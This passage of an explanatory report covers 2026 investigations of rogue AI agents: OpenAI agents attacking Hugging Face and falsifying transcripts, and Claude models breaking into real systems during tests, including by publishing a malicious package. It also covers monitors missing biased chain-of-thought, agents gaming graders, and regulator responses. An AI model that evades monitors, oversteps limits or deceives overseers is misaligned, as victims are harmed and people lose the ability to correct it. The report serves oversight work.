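A successful deception would be harder to find than the crude tests, and the investigators' search missed some of those, including tests by the agent that founded the board. The investigators argue that agents would be unlikely to go from obvious trials to perfect erasure without leaving some intermediate cases, and they found none. The argument is sensible, but much of the evidence for it comes from the same transcripts. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) made this point in a section heading of *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace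 Hack*: "The Transcripts Say That The Transcripts Could Not Be Tampered With".

The message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the machines running Artifactory, so they could probably have edited or deleted old messages. The investigators thought this unlikely, because the agents had little reason to do it and had failed at earlier attempts. But the investigators could not check, because their scope excluded events after 13 July and they had no transcripts from that period.

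Infrastructure logs can confirm what happened at Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues relied on the two companies' timelines for technical details of the break-in. The logs are much less useful for checking what agents did inside their own virtual computers or what they told one another.

### Using AI to analyse AI evidence

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read. OpenAI redacted some of the figures, but most transcripts were very long, and many contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the average were 5 million, to take a figure for illustration, 1,300 transcripts would contain 6.5 billion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 325,000 hours to read them, or roughly 160 years of full-time work. On the same assumptions, three people reading eight hours a day for six days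 would not have finished one transcript between them. At the highest speed OpenAI allowed the investigators, 400 million tokens a minute, a model could in principle process the whole set in about 16 minutes.

The investigators therefore gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive humans, and rated the importance of what they found. Other agents summarised the most striking examples, and the investigators then checked what they could. The model's cybersecurity restrictions interfered with the work until OpenAI turned them off. Hugging Face's staff had run into similar restrictions with other models.

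The results were often poor, and Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, and often failed to pick out what mattered.

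Bias was also a worry, because about 5% of the agents in the attack had themselves run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and had deliberately given the change a bland description. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators did not catch the model lying to them, but were not confident that they would have recognised a lie.

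A LessWrong commenter asked whether the investigators could have used Anthropic's Claude or an openly available model instead. OpenAI might well have refused to send its models' raw reasoning to a competitor. Running an open model on OpenAI's computers would have avoided that problem, and a second opinion from an unrelated model would have been a useful check even if that model was less capable.

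In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) treated the investigation as a real test of the idea that people can use AI to counter rogue AI, and judged that the idea had failed. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported the investigators' warning that relying on AI could weaken their findings. Greenblatt's own verdict was more mixed. He thought the investigators had reconstructed the overall story and understood fairly well how the agents reasoned on several important topics. But he believed the difficulty of understanding such incidents was growing faster than AI's ability to help.

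When an AI analyst finds a message or an action, a person can look it up and confirm it, but a finding that something was rare or absent is much harder to check. This is true of the report's most reassuring finding, that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to evade humans, although they constantly tried to fool automatic checks. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, and monitoring that OpenAI was still running had turned up nothing notable. But the finding rests largely on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts, and the investigators said their searches could have missed much clearer examples.

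The counts of motives should also be read with caution. An AI analyst examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. It classed 97 as interested in the grader, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully. Interest in the grader was probably more common than wanting to help, but the exact numbers are not very reliable.

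### Missing activity

Even the final set of records had gaps. The investigators repeated their test with 100 fresh messages and could attribute 99 of them to an agent in their transcripts, but for six of those they could not find the action that had produced the message. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of it. Some transcripts stopped too early, and others had gaps because the agent's container had been reset to an earlier state, which erased the agent's recent record and its memory of what it had done.

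Agents also communicated elsewhere, such as by exchanging files through an outside service or in Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through Artifactory. The investigators thought this plausible but did not examine it carefully. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the current time, and tested the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

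Gaps of this size hardly affect the main story, but they matter more for particular questions, such as why the attack died down. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all eleven that GPT-5.6 Sol had identified as the most important coordinators. Hugging Face did not lock out the remaining agents until the next day. The investigators suspected that some outside process had ended the runs but did not know what it was. It is therefore unclear from their report how much further the attack would have gone if those agents had kept running.

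### OpenAI's control over the report

OpenAI's redaction right had one exception, agreed in advance, which let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work in general language. They negotiated with OpenAI over how to mark all other redactions. They also put a statement at the top of the report to show whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text that both sides accepted. It says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the investigators' conclusions.

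That statement is a useful safeguard, because the investigators had seen the missing material and put their names to a judgement about it. But readers must still rely on that judgement. The material OpenAI removed included some of the background on how it had trained and used the main model. Readers might have found this more important than the investigators did, since training was outside the investigators' remit.

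OpenAI limited the public report to thirty direct quotations, so it left out most of the more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning in the investigators' private report to the company. The interpretation of an agent's motives can depend on its exact wording. One agent considered keeping a method to itself "to avoid swarm and service patch", and the investigators could not tell whether it feared that humans would notice what it was doing or merely that someone would fix the flaw. Readers can judge that phrase for themselves because the report quotes it, but where the report paraphrases, they have to rely on the investigators' interpretation.

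OpenAI reviewed several drafts and commented on their structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, as well as on confidential information, and Wijk and colleagues made changes in response. They explained in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies. Its May study was possible only because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had supplied their most capable internal models and extensive confidential information. They also worried that a report that embarrassed OpenAI would discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. These concerns influenced their drafting, but they stood by their findings.

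Few investigators are so open about such pressure, and their openness is a reason to trust their honesty. It does not remove the pressure, and METR later reached a separate agreement with Anthropic. Readers have good grounds to accept the factual findings, many of which embarrass OpenAI and come with a statement of how sure the investigators were. The report's praise for OpenAI, such as calling its staff "forthcoming" and the exercise "an excellent precedent", deserves more caution because tone was part of the negotiation.

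### The dispute over independence

Some readers thought the terms were too restrictive for the result to count as independent. A 27 August opinion article in the online publication Transformer called the new details scary and the limits of the investigation "terrifying". According to the extract in OODA Loop's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, the article argued that nobody responsible for advanced AI, whether in government, in the companies or among safety researchers, was prepared for what already existed.

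*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew its most detailed criticism from commenters on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, where the team had posted it. One commenter thought the team was far too small and asked why nobody was investigating the other times agents had taken over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. The same commenter warned that using GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst would fail completely if the models really were scheming together. Another objected to the word "independent" because OpenAI could redact the report, withdraw the free credits or decline to invite anyone next time. This commenter thought OpenAI was getting the good publicity of an independent investigation without having submitted to one, and proposed giving investigators the kind of access that US air-crash investigators have, with a law to require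 it after serious incidents if companies would not agree.

A third commenter argued that the three investigators should have withdrawn publicly once they realised that agents had been collaborating before the period they could study. A reply pointed out that root causes had been out of scope from the start. The commenter's objection is strong about the agents' general habits, since agents had been building message boards since May and the investigators could not study how that began. It is weaker about the attack itself, because the board that the attackers used dated from 8 July, and the investigators could follow in the founding agent's reasoning how it came up with the idea of leaving messages for others. They also found that this agent did not know about an earlier board set up the same day.

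If the investigators had withdrawn, they would have drawn attention to the restrictions, but the public would probably not have learned about the falsified transcripts or how the agents organised themselves. On LessWrong, defenders of the outside report noted that OpenAI had widened the investigators' access twice, and one moderator considered the report much better than having only the company's version. OpenAI's own report disappointed Mowshowitz, who thought it mostly confirmed what people already knew. He found the outside report far more revealing and chose to treat it as accurate.

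The two reports do not independently confirm each other. Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI for their data and for many facts they could not check, which they usually introduced with a phrase such as "OpenAI stated". OpenAI also acknowledged in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment had informed its own analysis. The outside investigators did not see that document before publication and had no mandate to verify it. Where the reports agree, they may be repeating the same evidence, so Hugging Face's records remain a better check on both.

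Cotra told Axios that the industry needed common rules, enforced uniformly and fairly, and minimum standards to keep models from being motivated to cheat on tests. She was talking about AI development in general, but the argument also applies to investigations. If every developer had to admit investigators after a serious incident, a critical report about one developer could not discourage the others from letting investigators in.

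## Anthropic's incidents and its agreement with METR

OpenAI's admission in July prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found that Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A later search found a fourth break-in. In September Anthropic published a much longer assessment of why its models had behaved as they did.

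### The four break-ins

All four incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercises. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic had also not told Claude which systems were off limits, and it had turned off the cybersecurity safeguards used in its public models.

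In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company online and attacked it. The model took passwords and other credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real and carried on. In September Anthropic said that the model had also deleted records, which Anthropic had not mentioned in July.

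Claude Mythos 5 read in its exercise that an employee of the fictional company would install a certain Python package. It noticed that no such package existed on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, and decided to publish a malicious one under that name. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account. It wanted a phone number to get the address, and tried and failed to get money for the number. Eventually it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them for malware. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to enter the firm's live database.

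An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it identified the machine as unrelated to the exercise. In the fourth case, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic has examined that case less closely, but does not think it was worse than the others.

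Anthropic notified the first three organisations on 27 July, three days after it discovered the break-ins. This was much faster than the 29 days OpenAI took to tell Services Australia. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. Unlike Hugging Face, which knew that someone had broken in, they might never have found out. But the earliest of the three break-ins dated from April, and Anthropic began looking only after a competitor's incident had become public.

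Anthropic's July review also missed the January break-in, because the AI agents it relied on to find runs with internet access overlooked the batch that contained it. Staff came across those transcripts in August while collecting material for METR's investigation.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. It filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. Claude found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This result depends on Claude's reading of other Claude models' transcripts.

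### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July Anthropic mostly blamed the set-up. It wrote that Claude had "arguably reasonably" believed that real systems were part of a simulation, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in the model's own aims or conduct). It also listed several differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, most of them favourable to Anthropic.

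By the end of August, Anthropic was also blaming faults in the models, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. In September, Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs. It had based those claims on what the models wrote in their chains of thought.

Its researchers had since tested those chains of thought. They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results its commands had returned during the incident, one result at a time. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly acknowledged signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions.

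The researchers also edited the transcript to include stronger signs that the systems were real, then reran Mythos 5 many times from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

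Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, which it called biased reasoning. It described the model's willingness to risk harm for the sake of a task as recklessness. In July, Anthropic had taken some comfort from the research model's decision to stop. But when the researchers ran that model again from earlier points in the transcript, it usually kept attacking.

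This work makes the self-investigation more credible, because it moved much of the blame from a set-up Anthropic shared with Irregular to Anthropic's own product. Anthropic also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, the most worrying case, so outsiders can check its interpretation. It searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. OpenAI's outside investigators could not have run experiments like these, because OpenAI had not given them access to the training or the main model.

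Anthropic tested whether automatic monitors that read a model's chain of thought would have caught the incidents. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated. This should worry anyone who uses AI to investigate AI. The AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation had a similar weakness, as they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about.

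### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Anthropic's September search had found no other incidents of similar severity, but this did not rule out less severe ones. On 9 October the company reported several unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude models had exploited software flaws on outside servers and bypassed restrictions to reach data that the owners charged for.

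The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had set to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent a tip. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the site had no description of the killer.

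The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after Claude submitted it. They then found it in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The department called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

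The tip did little harm, but the police could not have traced it to its source. Even with the complete text, they had no reason to suspect an AI model, let alone Anthropic's. Victims of a break-in may find traces of an intruder, but a false message from an agent can look like any other junk message. In such cases, the recipients depend on the developer to search its own records and promptly report what it finds.

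Anthropic attributed most of the October cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. The company said it had notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

### The terms of METR's investigation

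Anthropic was already discussing an outside review with METR in July, and by September they had signed an agreement for an independent investigation of the four break-ins. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to Anthropic's employees, whom the company permits to share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks. Any extension needs both sides' consent, though Anthropic wrote that it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

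As written, these terms are much better than those METR accepted at OpenAI, where it had six days on site and could not look into earlier incidents. In July Anthropic had also expected to let METR run the models involved, which would allow it to repeat the experiments on Mythos 5 or design different ones. Access to transcripts from other periods would also let the investigators look for milder versions of the same behaviour and judge whether Anthropic should have anticipated the break-ins.

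As of 5 December 2026, METR did not appear to have published its findings. Its home page featured its reports on the Hugging Face attack and on AI research at Anthropic, but nothing on the break-ins. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they had ended by late November. The investigators may simply have asked for more time. For now, the public has only Anthropic's account of these incidents and whatever its partners and victims have chosen to add.

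In mid-October Anthropic gave METR broader access for a different purpose, which was to assess the risks of Anthropic's models and practices. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators would instead see the private evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

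Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information. In a future incident, evaluators who already know the company's systems could start work on the first day, when logs are fresh, instead of spending a week negotiating access.

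Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised such an arrangement in September and compared it to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR had too few staff, was too close to the company, and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

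Gyges is right about authority. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic's commitment is voluntary. METR also fits poorly with one of Anthropic's own criteria, that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, because it could hardly do its work without the access and free credits that developers give it. This does not mean that METR will be lenient with Anthropic, and its recent reviews offer some evidence on that point.

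### What Anthropic has let METR publish

METR's other work at Anthropic gives some idea of what it may be able to publish about the break-ins. That work consisted of risk reviews rather than incident investigations. METR judged how dangerous Anthropic's models might be and whether the company had assessed them properly.

The terms were strictest for a short review published on 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic, but none to its conclusions. The reviewers had agreed to these terms before the October announcement, and they had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had little confidential evidence to reveal.

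Two reviews published on 5 November followed much deeper access. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether the findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the dangers of AI systems doing AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR's willingness to say so suggests that it was not only trying to please Anthropic.

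The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a redaction right can remove. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk. It also included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

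METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Redaction does most damage in cases like this, because readers need to see the evidence to form their own view when experts could reasonably disagree about it. They lose little by taking a trustworthy reviewer's word for evidence that points clearly one way.

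Redactions need not be heavy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The break-ins may also be less commercially sensitive than the speed of Anthropic's research, and Anthropic has already released one transcript with light redactions. The part about training is the most likely to be redacted because competitors would most like to read it, but METR would need it to explain where the behaviour came from.

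Such cuts would also do more harm to an incident report than to a risk review. A risk review can be useful even if readers learn only that experts consider the danger low. People who read about a break-in want to know what happened, in what order and who could have stopped it, which a conclusion alone doesn't tell them.

### When the evaluators are involved

Developers hire outside firms to test their models and would naturally turn to such specialists after an incident, but sometimes the specialists were involved in it. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in exercises built by Irregular, and one of the main questions is how the machines came to be online. Anthropic carried out its July review with Irregular, which also began its own investigation.

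It made sense to involve Irregular, which knew how its exercises worked. But Anthropic and Irregular each had an interest in how they divided the blame, and the public still does not know which of them made the mistake. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, in keeping with the practice of reviewing failures without blaming anyone. This is a sensible way to fix problems, but other developers can't learn from it whether Irregular's tests are safe to use.

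In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular promised stricter procedures for setting up tests. It also said the models had believed they were in simulations, a claim Anthropic came to regard as too strong. Irregular acknowledged that internet access had played a part in several incidents reported by different organisations. Someone ought to compare those cases, but an investigator invited by one developer will normally see only that developer's records.

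A government can have the same conflict of interest. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British state and would be an obvious choice to investigate an incident in Britain. On 4 August it reported an incident in its own testing. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and turned off the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions online, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms. OpenAI disclosed that its models had also been involved in incidents during outside tests, including the institute's.

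Girard reports in *Agents* that agents took 19 actions outside the permitted limits in ten of the 122 runs in the institute's exercise. They created false identities, proposed a malicious code change to real developers and erased traces after being detected. The institute found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet. Girard also noted that two specialist firms, one of them Irregular, had helped to build the institute's advanced tasks.

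In this case the usual positions of developer and outsider were reversed. The institute had the transcripts, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed them in mid-August, as the blog ai.rud.is (2026) observed. Anthropic later planned its own assessment of the model's behaviour, which would help to explain what the model did. But neither organisation is well placed to judge whether the institute should have put the model online without safeguards, because the institute would be judging its own decision and Anthropic wants the institute's goodwill.

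METR (2026) has reported security problems of its own. In March, someone stole a key to its account for public AI models and used about $600,000 worth of free credits over three weeks before METR noticed. In May, attackers probed its systems while a fault left some confidential data from unreleased models exposed. METR and its security consultants believe that nobody took any sensitive data, but developers who hesitate to share dangerous models with outsiders can cite these incidents.

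METR also had to check whether agents in its own tests had attacked anyone. In the same post, it reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of such attacks, and it promised a fuller update. Because METR searched its own records, this finding has the same weakness as a developer's assurance about itself.

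## Law enforcers with power to compel evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic could refuse any request from METR. By October 2026, three authorities with legal power to compel answers were looking into the same incidents: California's attorney general, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the European Commission. The two American authorities enforce general law, mainly consumer protection, and the Commission enforces the EU's AI Act. None of the three exists to find out why a model misbehaved. California has already sued OpenAI, while the other two are still gathering evidence.

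### California's subpoena and lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. His office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and announced the subpoena the next day in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026). Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta wanted more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. Bonta argued that developers are responsible for ensuring their models do not carry out cyberattacks, even during testing, and said his office would determine whether to hold OpenAI legally accountable.

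State law lets the attorney general demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony before filing a lawsuit. If a company refuses, the attorney general must ask a court to order it to comply. The company faces no automatic fine for refusing, and a judge can punish it for contempt only if it defies the order. Investigators must keep private business information confidential, and improper disclosure is a crime, but they can use their findings in court.

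Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that he accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and of deceiving the public about its safety practices. One claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. Both are general laws that lawyers have long used against other industries.

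Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If OpenAI admitted this to Bonta's own staff, they learned within weeks of more than 50 incidents that the public had not heard about, which would be some evidence that compulsion works. But Xinhua does not specify which investigators OpenAI told, and the totals depend on what counts as losing control. OpenAI had also given the public some idea of the scale on the day it received the subpoena, when it announced that it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models, though a single incident can lead to several notices.

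Despite the subpoena, Bonta wrote in the complaint that the true extent of OpenAI's violations was still unknown, and he blamed the company's lack of transparency. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published.

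Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total could be large, because California courts have sometimes counted every misleading communication as a separate violation. He also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and he wants a judge to order changes in how it operates, which may matter most for a company of OpenAI's size.

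A trial could answer questions that earlier investigations left open. On-call staff advised on 27 June that a suspicious run could continue, and the state's lawyers could question them under oath and obtain the messages they exchanged. A judge would have to decide which account to believe. If the parties settle first, the public may learn little more than the allegations in the complaint.

### The Federal Trade Commission

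On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas and can require documents, written answers and testimony. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC asked about security incidents and safeguards, and also asked for marketing materials and documents about privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company was pitching its planned stock-market listing.

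The FTC is interested in marketing because the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. To show deception, the agency would compare what a developer told customers about safety with what it knew. To show unfairness, it would have to prove a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh. An attack by an unreleased research model on another company fits neither test well. The FTC could therefore establish what OpenAI promised its customers without having a reason to investigate why so many agents took orders from a message board.

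As in California, refusing a demand does not bring an immediate penalty. A company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow the demand. If the company still refuses, the agency has to seek a federal court order. OpenAI has said it will "engage constructively", so the FTC may never need to go to court.

Material that the FTC obtains this way is confidential by law and exempt from freedom-of-information requests. If the agency closes the case, the public may never see any of it. Cases that lead to action commonly end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts duties, usually without admitting that it broke the law. The FTC publishes its complaint and the order, but not the underlying evidence. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice, though it can seek heavy penalties if the company later breaks the order. By early December, the FTC had announced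 no case against either developer.

The agency also plans to send demands to outside AI organisations. If those organisations include evaluators such as METR, developers may show invited investigators less, because anything they share could later reach the government. But either American enforcer could also demand that OpenAI hand over the private version of the outside report, which quotes far more of the agents' reasoning than the public version.

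### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has stronger powers on paper. It can require developers to supply documents and information. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. A developer that refuses or gives incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the American enforcers, the Commission can impose this fine without a court order, though the developer can challenge it before the EU's Court of Justice.

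Access to the model is the most useful of these powers for finding causes. The Commission could in principle insist on running the research prototype that OpenAI's outside investigators could not use, but it would need enough specialists to test it. Agence Europe reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

So far the Commission has used only its power to request information. It first did so in late August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The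 EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that formal investigations may follow in December or January, but a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Opening an investigation would not mean that the Commission had found a violation.

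The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research, testing or development of a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Lawyers quoted in October argued that the exemption covers these incidents because they happened during testing. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a trial that someone runs outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. An agent that escapes from a supposedly sealed test reaches the real world by accident, so its escape may not meet that definition.

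The Commission can reasonably argue that Article 55 covers incidents during a model's development. The article requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks (large-scale dangers to the EU) that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyberattacks among these dangers. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says existing rules can deal with rogue systems.

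This answer is more convincing for models that a developer already sells in the EU. The developer has duties covering those models, and it would be odd if the duties lapsed whenever its own staff tested them. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack is a harder case, because OpenAI never intended to release it. If the exemption applies to that model, the Commission could have extensive powers over only the less important part of the incident. The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's break-ins.

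Even a successful investigation would not necessarily give the public a full account. The Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information, and it includes no duty to publish a history of an incident.

### Laws that require developers to report

An authority can demand evidence only about incidents it knows of. Bonta opened his investigation after OpenAI publicly described the attack, and the victims in Anthropic's case noticed nothing until the company told them. Three laws try to require developers to report such incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and lawmakers later amended, closely follows California's SB 53 but gives developers less time to report.

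| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Models | Trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Same threshold | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Incidents | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Similar to California's | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches |
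| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

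The EU's deadlines in days come from a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. They run from when a developer learns that its model was involved. The Act itself requires reports only "without undue delay". The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition of a serious incident does not list separately. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act. OpenAI may have done so as a precaution, without conceding that the Act covers its internal tests.

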